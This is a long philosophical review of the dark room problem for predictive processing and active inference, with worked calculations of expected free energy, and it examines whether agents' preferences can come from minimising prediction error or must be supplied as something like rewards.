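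Sims (2017) sets out the dark room problem as an argument in *The Problems with Prediction*. If an agent acts only to minimise surprisal, it should look for a place where nothing unexpected reaches it. Such a place contains no food or mates, so a creature that lived this way would die without offspring. Since living things evidently survive and reproduce, something besides surprisal must drive their actions. The argument concerns only action, so someone who believes only that the brain perceives by predicting can accept every step.

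*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009), the paper with the simulated car, reports that friends and colleagues always raised the dark-room objection when they first heard the idea that agents avoid surprise. The paper partly accepts the objection, since people do shut their eyes in a dark room when they go to bed. Friston, Thornton and Clark later devoted a dialogue to it, *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), with Friston as the physicist, Thornton as the information theorist and Clark as the philosopher.

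Thornton turned the objection into a dilemma. People running round the edge of a pitch are surprising if you interpret the event as a football match, but not if you interpret it as an athletics meeting. If agents can adopt any interpretation they like, there will always be one that makes their behaviour unsurprising, and the theory is true by definition. If they have no interpretation and only count how often each input occurs, they should block out their senses or sit somewhere dull. The theory then has content, but it implies that animals are very stupid.

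Sims thinks the dark room problem is several problems. The negative problem is why an agent that minimises surprisal doesn't avoid stimulation altogether. The positive problem is why it would ever play, explore or take advantage of a windfall. Sims quotes Gershman and the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether a wolf that hunts only to stay in its ancestors' usual state should eat no more than usual when deer become plentiful, and whether a woman who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket. The problem of triviality is whether a theory that can answer these questions still rules anything out.

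### Getting hungry

Most people's first answer is hunger, which isn't enough because an agent in a dark room can predict that it will get hungry. When Clark describes the worry in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015), he includes "lack of food" among the predictions that come true in the dark. Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) quotes Klein's version, in which he lies there with his eyes shut and predicts that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Everyone agrees that a hungry person would leave, but we still need to explain why minimising prediction error would lead them to do so.

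Friston and colleagues gave a slightly more careful answer in 2009. They argued that an agent can't settle in any state of the world for good, so it will eventually meet surprising conditions such as dehydration. A body does use up water whether or not it moves, but a steady change needn't be surprising. After one day in the room without water, an agent that learns should expect to be more dehydrated the next day.

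The woman will leave the room, then, only if her expectation of being hydrated stays fixed while the evidence against it accumulates. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) suggests that natural selection may have built in an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar. This is plausible, and it accounts for hunger and thirst. The built-in level is a fixed expectation, like the 37 degrees in the example of the cold woman.

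Sims asks how such a level could resist revision. If the brain represents the body's needs, a prediction error should change that representation like any other. If the expectation is instead part of the body itself, such as its metabolism, evidence can't change it, but then it's unclear how metabolism takes part in the brain's inferences. Sims answers that chemistry can carry out inference of its own. Cyanobacteria photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night, and an internal clock keeps these chemically incompatible processes apart. The clock runs even without light cues, so one can treat its rhythm as a prior. When a bacterium photosynthesises at what should be night, phosphate builds up and resets the clock, much as a prediction error would revise a prior.

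The bacterium does something like inference without neurons, but it removes the error by correcting its clock. For prediction error to drive a hungry person out of a dark room, the person needs an expectation that doesn't get corrected.

### Creatures that don't expect the dark

Friston's main reply in the dialogue was that the objection confuses two quantities. The entropy of the agent's sensations, H(s), measures how varied they are and is low in a dark room for every agent. H(s|m) is the average surprisal of those sensations under the agent's model, m. An agent that expects a rich, changing environment will find the room very surprising and leave. Friston wrote elsewhere, as quoted by Sun and Firestone, that "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". Some cave-dwelling animals do expect them, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat might be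 happy to stay.

The distinction is correct, and a small calculation shows its effect. Suppose a woman's model gives darkness a probability of one third at any moment, which is about right for someone who sleeps eight hours a night. The table gives her average surprisal for three ways of living, first if her model stays fixed and then if it adapts to what she experiences.

| Way of living | Model fixed | Model adapts |
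|---|---|---|
| Always in the dark | 1.10 | 0 |
| Dark a third of the time | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Always in the light | 0.41 | 0 |

If her model is fixed, the dark room is the worst of the three, as Friston says. But if her model adapts, the room becomes perfectly predictable and surprises her less than her old life did. So the reply works only if the dark violates an expectation that she keeps however long she stays there, not just one she had when she went in.

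The bottom row is also a problem, because even with a fixed model she would do best never to turn the lights off. Friston would presumably answer that a good model of a changing world includes the changes. If she expects darkness after sixteen hours of light, a lamp at three in the morning is surprising. Schwartenbeck and colleagues instead score a plan by the divergence between its likely outcomes and the outcomes the agent desires. On this measure her ordinary life scores zero, endless light 0.41 and endless darkness 1.10. But the score is no longer plain surprisal, since it favours variety. Schwartenbeck and colleagues also state that the desired distribution is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on sensory input.

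In a 2009 simulation, Friston and colleagues put such an agent in an environment where everything comes to rest if left alone, much like a dark room. They gave it a model in which it always moved along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never quite repeats, and made it extremely confident of this. The agent kept moving along the path and resisted when an outside force pushed it off. When they switched off its ability to act, it drifted around the resting point. But as with the car on the hill, the modellers had chosen the expectation that drove the movement.

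In nature there is no modeller, so the reply has to explain why creatures have one model and not another. Thornton pressed this point by imagining four camera robots in a football stadium, all reducing their surprisal but each assigning probabilities in its own way. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. Another does nothing, because its model gives blobs a high probability. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, whose pattern suits its model. The last recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

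Clark thought that selection would eliminate the useless robots, and Friston agreed that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark then objected that one must first specify the robots' niche and the period over which they compete, and that the theory determines neither. A wood has many kinds of inhabitant, and it's unclear what would make one of them the best. Friston replied that one could in principle rank the woodland creatures by the long-run entropy of their sensations. A tick would presumably rank above a fox by that standard, because it spends much of its life waiting on a stem.

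Foxes survived, while any relatives that preferred dark rooms starved. This explains why most existing models are unsuited to dark rooms, but the explanation doesn't require a fox to minimise anything.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019) used a simulated agent to study the problem in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. They argue that the paradox arises mainly from an assumption about perception, that an agent should have an accurate model of its world. The right-hand column of the table supports this, since the room comes out best only when the woman's model comes to fit it. If the model is there to guide action, it doesn't have to fit the room.

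Their proposal is hard to reconcile with Friston's statement in the dialogue that a creature minimising free energy becomes an optimal model of its environment. Later work in active inference has moved towards their view. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (Fisher and Hohwy, 2024) quotes a passage from that work, according to which the agent's model can't simply mimic what happens outside and must also specify the conditions the agent needs to exist. But if accuracy no longer determines the model, something else must determine in which direction it is wrong. In a separate commentary, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) write that sensible behaviour arises if the model predicts *rewarding* states. Their account therefore makes reward part of the explanation again.

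### A room with everything

Two groups of proponents answered Sun and Firestone in 2020. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark rely on optimistic predictions, such as an animal continuing to expect adequate blood sugar throughout a famine. They allow for optimism about much more than the body, and cite the placebo effect, in which confidently expecting relief reduces pain by an amount that varies with the confidence. The placebo effect shows that an expectation can change the body, but it's weaker evidence about motivation, because the patient doesn't have to go anywhere to get relief.

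Sun and Firestone responded by improving the dark room. They added a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body requires, and called the result the Homeostatic Room. If the states we expect are the ones that keep us alive, this room should be ideal for us, but it seems unlikely that we would stay in it.

A proponent can reply that people are also optimistic about which friends they will see and which hikes they will take. Van de Cruys and colleagues propose that some precise predictions are innate, others become precise through repetition, as habits do, and children take over others from their parents and peers. On their account, a hunger striker's political expectation temporarily becomes more precise than the bodily ones. This is better than listing predictions after seeing what people do.

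But it doesn't obviously explain why anyone would leave the Homeostatic Room. After a year there, lying in bed is the woman's best-established habit, and if repetition makes predictions precise, she should by now predict very confidently that she will stay. Meanwhile, her prediction that she will go hiking has failed every weekend. Van de Cruys and colleagues themselves hold that too much disappointment lowers the precision of an expectation, and give the example of a child who thinks she is a maths whiz and revises her opinion when she turns out not to be. By the same process, the woman should gradually stop seeing herself as a hiker. Learned predictions adapt to the room, so the predictions that make her leave must be ones she can't unlearn.

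Sims's answer to the lottery example has a similar difficulty. The poor woman expects to stay poor, but at a deeper level she expects to be fed and to have resources, so she takes the ticket. Sims gets the right result, but only by ranking the prediction that would be good for her if it came true above the one that experience supports.

Cases like these support the objection that optimism presupposes desire, which Sun and Firestone illustrated with the ascetic. They deny that optimistic outcomes can be defined as those that evolution favours, because the ascetic wants something else. That inference is a little hasty, since evolution might have given people general tendencies that lead to asceticism in unusual circumstances. The objection is easier to see when one considers how to build an agent. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that once an organism's body and niche have "seeded" it with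 initial expectations, everything else follows from minimising long-term error. But an engineer who wanted to build an agent that leaves the Homeostatic Room would have to choose those seeds, and she couldn't do so without knowing what the agent was supposed to want.

Fisher and Hohwy, themselves proponents, don't like the optimism reply either. An agent that expects to sit in the dark and looks for a dark room is also making its prediction come true, but nobody would call it optimistic. They propose that the agent leaves because it expects things to change. No state of affairs lasts, so the agent becomes less confident in its predictions about the room and moves on to somewhere that may be safe for a bit longer.

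Fisher and Hohwy hold that a good agent tracks how volatile its input is. Little changes in a dark room, so an agent that did this there would come to expect less change. If it still expects change, that expectation is one more fixed prediction, and it gives the agent no reason to prefer the kitchen to another dark room.

### Leaving in order to learn

The other group of proponents appealed to the future. According to Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), leaving the room increases prediction error for a while, but it teaches the agent about the world, and the agent can then predict better for the rest of its life. Their agents choose plans by expected free energy, which gives credit for information gain, meaning how far new observations would change the agent's beliefs. They stress that this credit comes out of the mathematics and isn't an extra that they bolted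 on. (Whether it really does is a question about how one derives expected free energy.)

If the reply is a claim about total error, simple arithmetic counts against it. Suppose the woman accumulates 0.1 units of surprisal a day if she stays in. If she goes out, she accumulates 50 units in the first month, while she learns her way around the town, and half a unit a day after that. After a year, the total is about 37 units for staying in and about 218 for going out, and the gap keeps growing. Learning about the town reduces her errors about it, but she wouldn't need to make any predictions about the town if she stayed in.

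If the woman in the dark room will have to leave one day anyway, she can reduce her surprise over the long run by finding out in advance where the food is. This makes curiosity useful, which is probably a large part of why animals have it. But she needs some other reason to leave eventually, such as a fixed expectation of being fed. Alternatively, the theory could treat information as good in itself. She would then go out, but she would have two aims, gaining information and avoiding surprise, which can conflict.

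Sun and Firestone ask whether people are supposed to minimise their error over a day, a lifetime, or the history of the species. A terminally ill patient who finally takes the exciting trip she always wanted will have little time to benefit from better predictions. People also replay songs they know by heart, from which they learn nothing. A desire for low error easily explains the songs, and a desire for information the trip, so proponents of a theory that includes both need to specify in advance how much each one counts.

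A reasonable defence is that the patient needn't be calculating anything. If curiosity helped her ancestors to survive, she will have inherited a taste for new places that persists after her diagnosis, just as people stay interested in sex after they have had all the children they want. This may well be true, but it means that she travels because she has the taste. The prediction errors it spared her ancestors are part of how she came to have it. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and describe such behaviour as rare. Sun and Firestone think such behaviour is a large part of what makes a human life worth living, so a theory of everything people do can't ignore it.

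Schwartenbeck and colleagues explain why agents seek variety without appealing to later benefits. When an agent values several outcomes about equally, their score favours plans that might lead to any of them, whereas an agent with a clear favourite sticks to it. They think this is why people like more variety in chocolate bars than in cars. This addresses Sims's positive problem, but the agent varies its behaviour among outcomes that its fixed goals already favour, so those goals exclude the dark room before the agent starts exploring.

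### What the replies leave standing

The claim about persistence comes through best. Friston's point that surprisal depends on the model is enough to show that creatures can stay within their usual range of states without hiding in the dark, so long as selection has given them suitable bodies and expectations. He called the reasoning a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection. Klein thinks that the free energy principle escapes the dark room only by becoming a highly idealised model, one that is literally false of real animals, though physicists get plenty of use out of frictionless planes. (Sun and Firestone's comparison with behaviourism, where "self-reinforcement" could explain anything, is a further charge against this reply.)

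The appeals to hunger and to optimism also defend a claim about planning, but it is the one Christiano called algorithm A, in which the agent turns its preferences into beliefs and acts to make those beliefs true. Both appeals add to bare error minimisation a set of outcomes that the agent keeps expecting whatever happens to it. For hunger, the set is short and biology supplies most of it. For optimism, it has to include friends and hikes, so it looks very much like a list of what the person wants.

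Only the appeal to learning is an attempt to save algorithm B, in which low future error is itself the goal. It adds a period over which errors are counted, plus either a need that eventually forces the agent out or a liking for information that doesn't depend on the errors it prevents. Sims mentions an easier solution, giving the brain a second system that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. This would deal with the negative, positive and triviality problems at once. Few proponents want it, because much of the theory's appeal was that it explained perception and action by a single principle.

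## Can planning to reduce expected free energy supply values, or does it presuppose them?

Most recent modellers have given the agent a way to compare plans instead of adding a second system. According to Junker and colleagues, this approach began with a 2015 paper by Friston and others, and it changed the theory more than its supporters or critics noticed. An agent with optimistic predictions eats because it falsely predicts a full stomach. The newer kind of agent can know that its stomach is empty. It works out what it would observe under each available plan, calculates each plan's expected free energy, and favours the plans with the lowest values.

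This agent doesn't have to believe anything false, unlike the cold woman whose need for warmth distorted her belief about her temperature. It can also look ahead, which a reflex can't do. It's less clear whether the score explains why an animal wants food, or whether the modeller has to build that preference into the model first.

### How a plan gets its score

The models contain three sets of numbers, labelled A, B and C. Matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state of the world, such as the chance that a bush smells sweet if its berries are ripe. Matrix B gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another. Together they make up the agent's world model, and the agent can learn both from experience. C is a probability distribution over outcomes that represents the agent's prior preferences, but a high probability in C means that the agent seeks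 an outcome, however rare it is.

To assess a plan, the agent uses B to predict which states the plan would lead to, and A to predict what it would observe there. This gives a distribution q(o|plan), and the score is

G = KL[q(o|plan) || p(o|C)] + E[H(p(o|s))]

where p(o|C) is the preferred distribution and H is entropy. The first term, the risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The second term, the ambiguity, is high when the agent would be in states where its observations told it little. If the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the same score can also take the form

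G = −E[ln p(o|C)] − information gain

where the information gain is the average divergence between the agent's beliefs after the new observation and its beliefs before it. The agent then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes the probability of each plan proportional to exp(−G).

Suppose an animal thinks a fruit is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, and doesn't mind which. It can sniff the fruit, which always reveals whether it is ripe, or glance at it in the dusk, when any fruit looks ripe half the time. Neither plan has any risk, because both produce outcomes in the even proportions the animal prefers. But the glance has an ambiguity of 0.69 and the sniff has none, so the animal favours sniffing. The second formula gives the same scores, since sniffing gains 0.69 in information and glancing gains none.

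### One world, three sets of preferences

Suppose an animal can stay in or go foraging. If it stays in, it will certainly be hungry. If it forages, it is equally likely to be fed or hungry. It can always tell whether it is fed or hungry, so there is no ambiguity and G equals the risk. With preferences of 0.9 for fed and 0.1 for hungry, G is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 for staying in and 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 for foraging. The table compares these values with those for two other sets of preferences.

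| Preferences (fed, hungry) | G for staying in | G for foraging | Probability of foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.51 | 86% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 67% |

The animal has the same world model in every row, including where food is and how likely it is to find some. Only its preferences can explain why it favours foraging in the first row and staying put in the second.

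An animal that literally minimised the surprisal it expected under its own forecasts would stay in, whatever its preferences. It can forecast the result of staying in with certainty, so its expected surprisal is zero if it stays in and 0.69 if it forages, which is the dark-room problem again. A score that ranks foraging above staying in must therefore include something besides how well the animal can forecast.

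The bottom row is the proponents' best case, because the animal leaves without any preference for food. It leaves because foraging has an uncertain result and staying in does not. But it would be just as keen to leave if the two possible results of going out were hunger and a broken leg, so long as they were equally likely and it had no preference between them. The formula for G does supply a value of a sort, a taste for finding things out, but the modeller has to fill in C to make the animal prefer a meal to an injury.

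### Turning rewards into preferences

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give a rule for filling in C from a reward function:

p(o|C) ∝ exp(βr(o))

This is the translation Christiano used in algorithm A, with a scale β added. If being fed brings a reward of 1 and being hungry brings 0, a β of 2.2 produces the preferences in the top row of the table, and a β of zero produces the flat ones. Taking logarithms reverses the translation, since r(o) equals ln p(o|C)/β plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Anyone who knows an agent's β can therefore work out its rewards from its preferences, or its preferences from its rewards.

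The scale matters because G is sensitive to it. If one doubles all the rewards of an ordinary reward-maximiser, it makes the same choices as before. In a model without ambiguity, however, choosing the plan with the lowest G amounts to maximising

E[r] + H/β

where H is the entropy of the plan's outcomes. When β is small, the agent gives up a lot of reward for the sake of varied outcomes.

This can lead an animal to favour a place where it sometimes goes hungry. Suppose the animal with preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 can hunt in one of two valleys. It always finds food in the first, and finds food nine nights out of ten in the second. The first valley scores 0.11 and the second scores zero, because its outcomes match the preferences perfectly. Lower scores are better, so the animal slightly favours the second valley. This is the problem that vV_Vv found in algorithm A. Raising β to 4.6 makes the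 preferences 0.99 and 0.01. The first valley then scores 0.01 and the second 0.14, so the animal chooses the first.

Da Costa and colleagues, who include Friston, describe the preference for variety as keeping one's options open. Keeping its options open gives an agent good reason to know about both valleys, but little reason to want its next meal to be uncertain.

They also prove when this kind of agent maximises reward. β has to grow without limit, so that the agent prefers only the most rewarding outcomes. The agent also has to know how its actions change the world, and its inferences have to be exact. Even then, the standard method of choosing actions is guaranteed to be optimal only when the agent plans a single step ahead.

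The standard method fails on longer plans because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a fox comes to a fork in a path. The left path leads to a ridge where the fox can see which of two burrows holds a rabbit, and it will then have time to reach either. The right path leads to a rubbish heap that has food 60% of the time. The fox should go left, because it will then always eat. But "ridge, then north burrow" and "ridge, then south burrow" each lead to food only half the time, so a fox that scores fixed sequences goes to the rubbish heap.

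A later method, "sophisticated inference", fixes this by assuming that the agent will also choose well at each later step, given what it has learned by then. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this version collects the most reward over any finite number of steps, although the version used in practice relies on approximate inference and so may fall short. This makes it hard to maintain that active inference and reinforcement learning are rival accounts of what agents pursue. But the proof takes the reward function as known. It shows that an agent whose preferences encode a reward will pursue that reward, without explaining where the reward comes from.

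### Does the score follow from the free energy principle?

Proponents might accept all this and still argue that the form of an animal's motivation follows from the fact that it exists, even if the contents of C don't. They could reason that anything that persists must minimise free energy, and that planning to minimise free energy means minimising G.

The usual argument that an organism that minimises free energy must expect to follow plans that keep it low is a *reductio ad absurdum*. Such an organism must have some expectation about what it will do. If it expected to follow plans that raise its free energy, it would follow them, which contradicts the assumption that it minimises free energy.

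Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, point out that this argument needs a definition of the free energy of a future that hasn't happened yet, and that G isn't the obvious one. They think a suitable definition should keep two properties of ordinary free energy. It should measure how far the agent's updated beliefs are from its model, and it should be an upper bound on surprisal, since surprisal is what the principle is about. Their candidate, the "free energy of the future", has both:

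E[ln q(s|o) − ln p(o,s)]

This is the ordinary formula, averaged over the observations that the agent expects the plan to produce. The corresponding formula for G is

E[ln q(s|plan) − ln p(o,s)]

The expected free energy, G, and the free energy of the future both contain p(o,s), a model of the world that the modeller has biased towards the agent's preferences. They differ only in that G contains the agent's belief before the observation, while the free energy of the future contains its belief afterwards. G therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. On this account, G favours exploration because its definition subtracts the information gain, a term that Millidge and colleagues say is there "by construction".

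In the foraging example, with preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, the free energy of the future is 2.30 for staying in and 1.20 for foraging. The animal still goes out, because it prefers food. With flat preferences, both plans come to 0.69, and the animal has no reason to leave. Millidge and colleagues claim that an agent using this quantity would try to explore as little as possible. That claim seems to depend on how one splits up the formula and which part one holds fixed. When the animal's preferences concern only outcomes, as they do here, information is neither credited nor penalised. Even this weaker conclusion is damaging, because the credit for information was what made the animal with no preferences go out.

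Unlike ordinary free energy, G is usually lower than the expected surprisal, so reducing G doesn't limit how high surprisal can be. Suppose the animal mildly prefers hunger, by 0.6 to 0.4. Measured against those preferences, its expected surprisal is 0.51 if it stays in and 0.71 if it forages. But G is 0.51 for staying in and only 0.02 for foraging, because of what the animal would learn. It therefore forages and increases its expected surprisal, although the principle is that organisms reduce surprisal.

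Millidge also co-wrote the reply to Sun and Firestone, published the same year, which stressed that the credit for information comes out of the mathematics. The two papers don't quite contradict each other. The credit does follow by algebra once one has adopted G, but *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* denies that one gets G simply by extending free energy into the future.

Millidge and colleagues consider the information term useful and want to keep it. They propose starting from the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This objective gives the same credit for information and reduces to ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so the agent can use it for both perceiving and planning. They even think one could argue that the free energy principle requires this objective, and perhaps it does. But the agent then needs two models, an accurate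 one for making forecasts and a biased one of what it wants, and the modeller still has to supply the bias. A successful derivation would explain why animals are curious, but not why they are curious about where the berries are rather than about starvation.

A more recent analysis suggests that the derivation is still unsettled. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) examines whether the four formulas for G in the literature can all be derived from a single definition. In one setting they can, but nobody had justified the definition, and the modeller can't freely choose the agent's preferences over observations. In another setting the definition has a justification, but only two of the formulas follow from it.

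To illustrate the restriction on preferences, suppose an animal's sense of fullness is right 80% of the time. If the modeller specifies preferences over the states of its stomach, and uses A to work out what these imply for its sensations, the probability of feeling full must be between 0.2 and 0.8. No preference about the stomach therefore corresponds to a preference of 0.9 for feeling full. The journal version of *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* ends by discussing a proposed unification that does appeal to the free energy principle, but for systems without random fluctuations, which animals don't seem to be.

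### Expecting blue and wanting red

If C has to come from outside the theory of prediction, it matters what C is. In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describe it as a kind of belief. They write that using expected free energy "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief" (quoted by Junker and colleagues), and admit that this will look strange to people who come from reinforcement learning.

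They say this because the agent in these models treats its own future behaviour as something to infer, rather than first scoring the plans and then deciding. It begins with a prior belief that it will follow plans with a low G. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, call this one of the key moves of active inference. The agent then acts as it expects to act. So in a sense everything in the model is a belief, including the preference for coffee over tea.

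Junker and colleagues reply that the label matters less than what C does. They imagine an agent in a world that contains only red and blue things. Its C matrix encodes a preference for seeing red. The agent starts out not knowing what colour anything is, explores, and meets only blue things. It updates its A matrix so that it expects blue wherever it goes, but its C matrix still encodes a preference for red. Junker and colleagues conclude that the agent has both beliefs and desires in Hume's sense.

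This argument looks sound. The agent compares its plans with C and doesn't revise C however much blue it observes, so C guides action and has the direction of fit of a desire. One could call C a prior belief about what the agent will observe, but it would be a very strange belief for an agent that has just learned that red things don't exist. Someone could insist on the word "belief" to keep the theory unified, but the theory would then be unified only in its notation.

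Some people who work within the framework at least partly agree. Junker and colleagues report that Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer argued in 2022 that parts of the expected free energy formula play the role of desires in everyday psychology. Hyland and Albarracin's *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) presents the free energy principle as an account of systems whose internal states can be read as beliefs about their surroundings, and adds that agents' internal states also embody preferences.

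Friston has sometimes taken the opposite view, that there are really no goals or rewards, only systems that seem to predict their surroundings. Whether this follows from the free energy principle depends on how one reads the principle. If it means that every self-maintaining system has a mechanism for minimising free energy, and that no such mechanism can contain desires, then these systems have no desires. If it means only that one can describe any such system *as if* it minimised free energy, the system can have any mechanism, including one that contains desires. Junker and colleagues also note that one can use G in a model without accepting the principle.

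Separating C from the world model solves problems that optimistic predictions left open. The person who leaves most of her cash at home before an evening out can now use her world model to forecast that a full wallet will lead her to drink too much, and compare this with her preference for staying sober. Someone on a diet can work out that she would enjoy the cake, and that eating it would satisfy one of her preferences, and still follow a plan of not eating it. To resist the cake, an agent with only optimistic predictions has to keep predicting that it won't eat it.

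The separation isn't complete in practice, because what an agent wants affects what it observes. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) compares two ways of making a simulated agent give priority to a bodily need. Changing the precision altered the evidence the agent received and how it used that evidence, while changing the preferences altered which outcomes it pursued. This is the distinction between reliability and urgency that Kiverstein and colleagues' account tended to blur. But the preferences also changed what the agent learned about its own body, although they appear nowhere in the learning rule. An agent with a strong preference for relieving one need passes through a narrower range of bodily states and learns little about the states it rarely visits. A Humean can accept this, because a desire can affect what someone learns without being a belief, as when love of the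 sea leads someone to learn about tides.

### Learning what to want

A theory that aims to explain motivation by inference could still succeed if the agent acquired C by inference. Noor Sajid and others proposed a way to do this in 2021, which Junker and colleagues describe in some detail. The agent first explores without any preferences and learns how its surroundings work. It then learns C from the outcomes it observes, using the same kind of Bayesian updating it uses for A and B. The more often it observes an outcome, the more it prefers that outcome. Eventually it stops exploring and seeks the outcomes it prefers.

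In the simplest version of such a rule, the agent starts with one imaginary observation of each outcome and adds each real observation to the tally. Suppose the foraging animal begins with flat preferences and, through bad luck, goes hungry on each of its first eight nights. Its tally is now one for fed and nine for hungry, so its preferences are 0.1 and 0.9, as in the second row of the table, and it will favour staying in.

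Sajid and her co-authors found something similar in their simulations. In environments where the agent met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to prefer obstacles. The researchers acknowledged that this can be a poor strategy.

Junker and colleagues give a friendlier example, in which the agent moves to an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, notices this, and orders spaghetti more often still. It ends up convinced that it is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, though the taste of the food has played no part in the process. A real diner can dislike a dish after one mouthful, and nobody needs repeated trials to learn that they dislike pain.

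The rule is somewhat plausible as an account of habit. People do grow fond of the view from their kitchen window, though probably few of them would have chosen it beforehand. But the rule revives the problem of the woman in the Homeostatic Room, whose habit of lying in bed got stronger every day. It also removes the separation that made these models attractive. If the same evidence changes A, B and C in the same way, the agent in the blue world will come to like blue, and liking will always end up following expectation.

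Junker and colleagues see a dilemma here. If preferences change by the same Bayesian rule as beliefs, the theory stays simple, but it can't explain how anyone goes on wanting what she has learned not to expect. If preferences change by some other rule, the theory needs a second kind of learning that responds to whether an outcome was good. The mathematics allows this. C could change, for instance, according to whether a meal restored the animal's blood sugar. But a signal that depends on how well a meal turned out, and strengthens or weakens the animal's desire for similar meals, is hard to tell apart from a reward.

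### Where modellers get their preferences

In practice, most modellers write C themselves. Torresan and colleagues state that active inference agents generally can't learn what they ought to do, with a few exceptions such as Sajid's work, and that the choice of preferences has had hardly any attention. They compare writing C to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning. The resemblance is even closer in larger applications, where modellers often take a reinforcement learning environment, treat its reward signal as one of the agent's observations, and have the agent prefer to observe high rewards.

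Torresan and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by training agents to cross a grid of nine tiles from one corner to the opposite one. The agents didn't know at first what their actions would do. They could consider 256 plans of four moves each, of which six reached the goal. Some agents had "hard" preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one tile, and others had "soft" preferences, which also gave some probability to nearby tiles. Half of the agents also had "goal shaping", meaning that their preferences changed at each step to mark out a route.

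With hard preferences and a marked route, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents without a marked route took longer to learn and kept making mistakes. Their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 of 200 and then recovered, with at least 60% of them reaching the goal in most later episodes. But they eventually found all six successful routes and learned more about how the grid worked. We would expect much the same of agents trained by reward, which learn a task quickly but learn little else when the designer rewards every step in the right direction.

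The mistakes arose because agents without a marked route often gave good scores to plans that led nowhere near the goal. They had hardly tried those plans and didn't know where they led. Suppose C gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each other tile 0.01. Each step that the agent expects to spend on a particular wrong tile adds 4.6 to a plan's risk, but a step on which it could equally well be on any tile adds only 1.9. A familiar four-step route to the goal spends its first three steps on wrong tiles, so its risk is about 13.9. A four-step plan that could leave the agent on any tile at every step has a risk of only about 7.6. A second term in the agents' calculations counts against plans with such uncertain results, but in the experiment it wasn't always large enough to offset their lower risk.

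Torresan and colleagues point out that this makes agents explore, which can be seen as useful. But it is an unintended effect of applying a single set of preferences to every step of the journey, and the modeller can reduce it by softening the preferences. So the person who writes C has to decide what the agent should prefer, how strongly, and when.

An agent might also get by with almost no preferences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared two simulated agents in a world of 25 squares, with food in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, and a meal restored up to 15. An agent that ran out of energy could never move again. Food came and went at both corners, and an agent had to stand on a corner to tell whether it had food.

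The active inference agent had the same preference for every combination of place and energy level, except for a low preference for having no energy. The other agent followed the "maximum occupancy principle". It had no preferences over outcomes and tried to keep its future actions as varied as possible. A dead agent can only stay put, so this agent avoided starving to keep having choices.

Both agents fed themselves, but the active inference agent tended to settle at one corner. It survived longest when it almost always chose the plan with the best score, and it then visited very little of the grid. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also adjusted it so that its choices were about as variable as the maximum occupancy agent's and the two survived for similar lengths of time. It still moved between the two food sources just 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agent.

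The ambiguity term helps to explain why. Away from the food, the agent's signals about both corners were coin flips, which gives an ambiguity of 1.39 at each step. Standing on one of the corners halves this. So the active inference agent had a reason besides the food to stay at home, the reverse of what the information term did for the animal with flat preferences. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that in a world with more to find out in more places, the same term would probably encourage the agent to travel. Whether such an agent looks adventurous or timid depends a good deal on where the modeller puts the uncertainty.

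The maximum occupancy agent challenges the idea that an agent can't behave sensibly without a list of what is good for it. It seeks food without being told that food is good, because a dead agent has no choices. (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite an argument by Kiefer that the two approaches differ mainly in whether the condition that keeps the agent alive is stated openly.) But this doesn't support the view that values come from minimising prediction error, because an agent that tries to keep its actions varied is, if anything, making itself harder to predict. Its designers also chose variety as its goal. And it's difficult to see how the same goal could produce Sun and Firestone's ascetic, who has plenty of choices and gives most of them up.

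## Do reinforcement-learning agents minimise prediction error?

As with the maximum occupancy agent, we don't have to guess a reinforcement-learning agent's goals from its behaviour, because its designers specified what it is rewarded for. If a drive towards low prediction error made agents capable, engineers could simply have rewarded them for it. A few have done so, with interesting results, but many more have used prediction errors to train agents that pursue something else, and some have rewarded agents for making prediction errors.

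### Learning from errors and acting for reward

Engineers also call the reward-prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), the temporal-difference error, because it compares estimates of value from two successive moments. After each step, the agent uses it to correct the value of the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

where α is a learning rate between zero and one.

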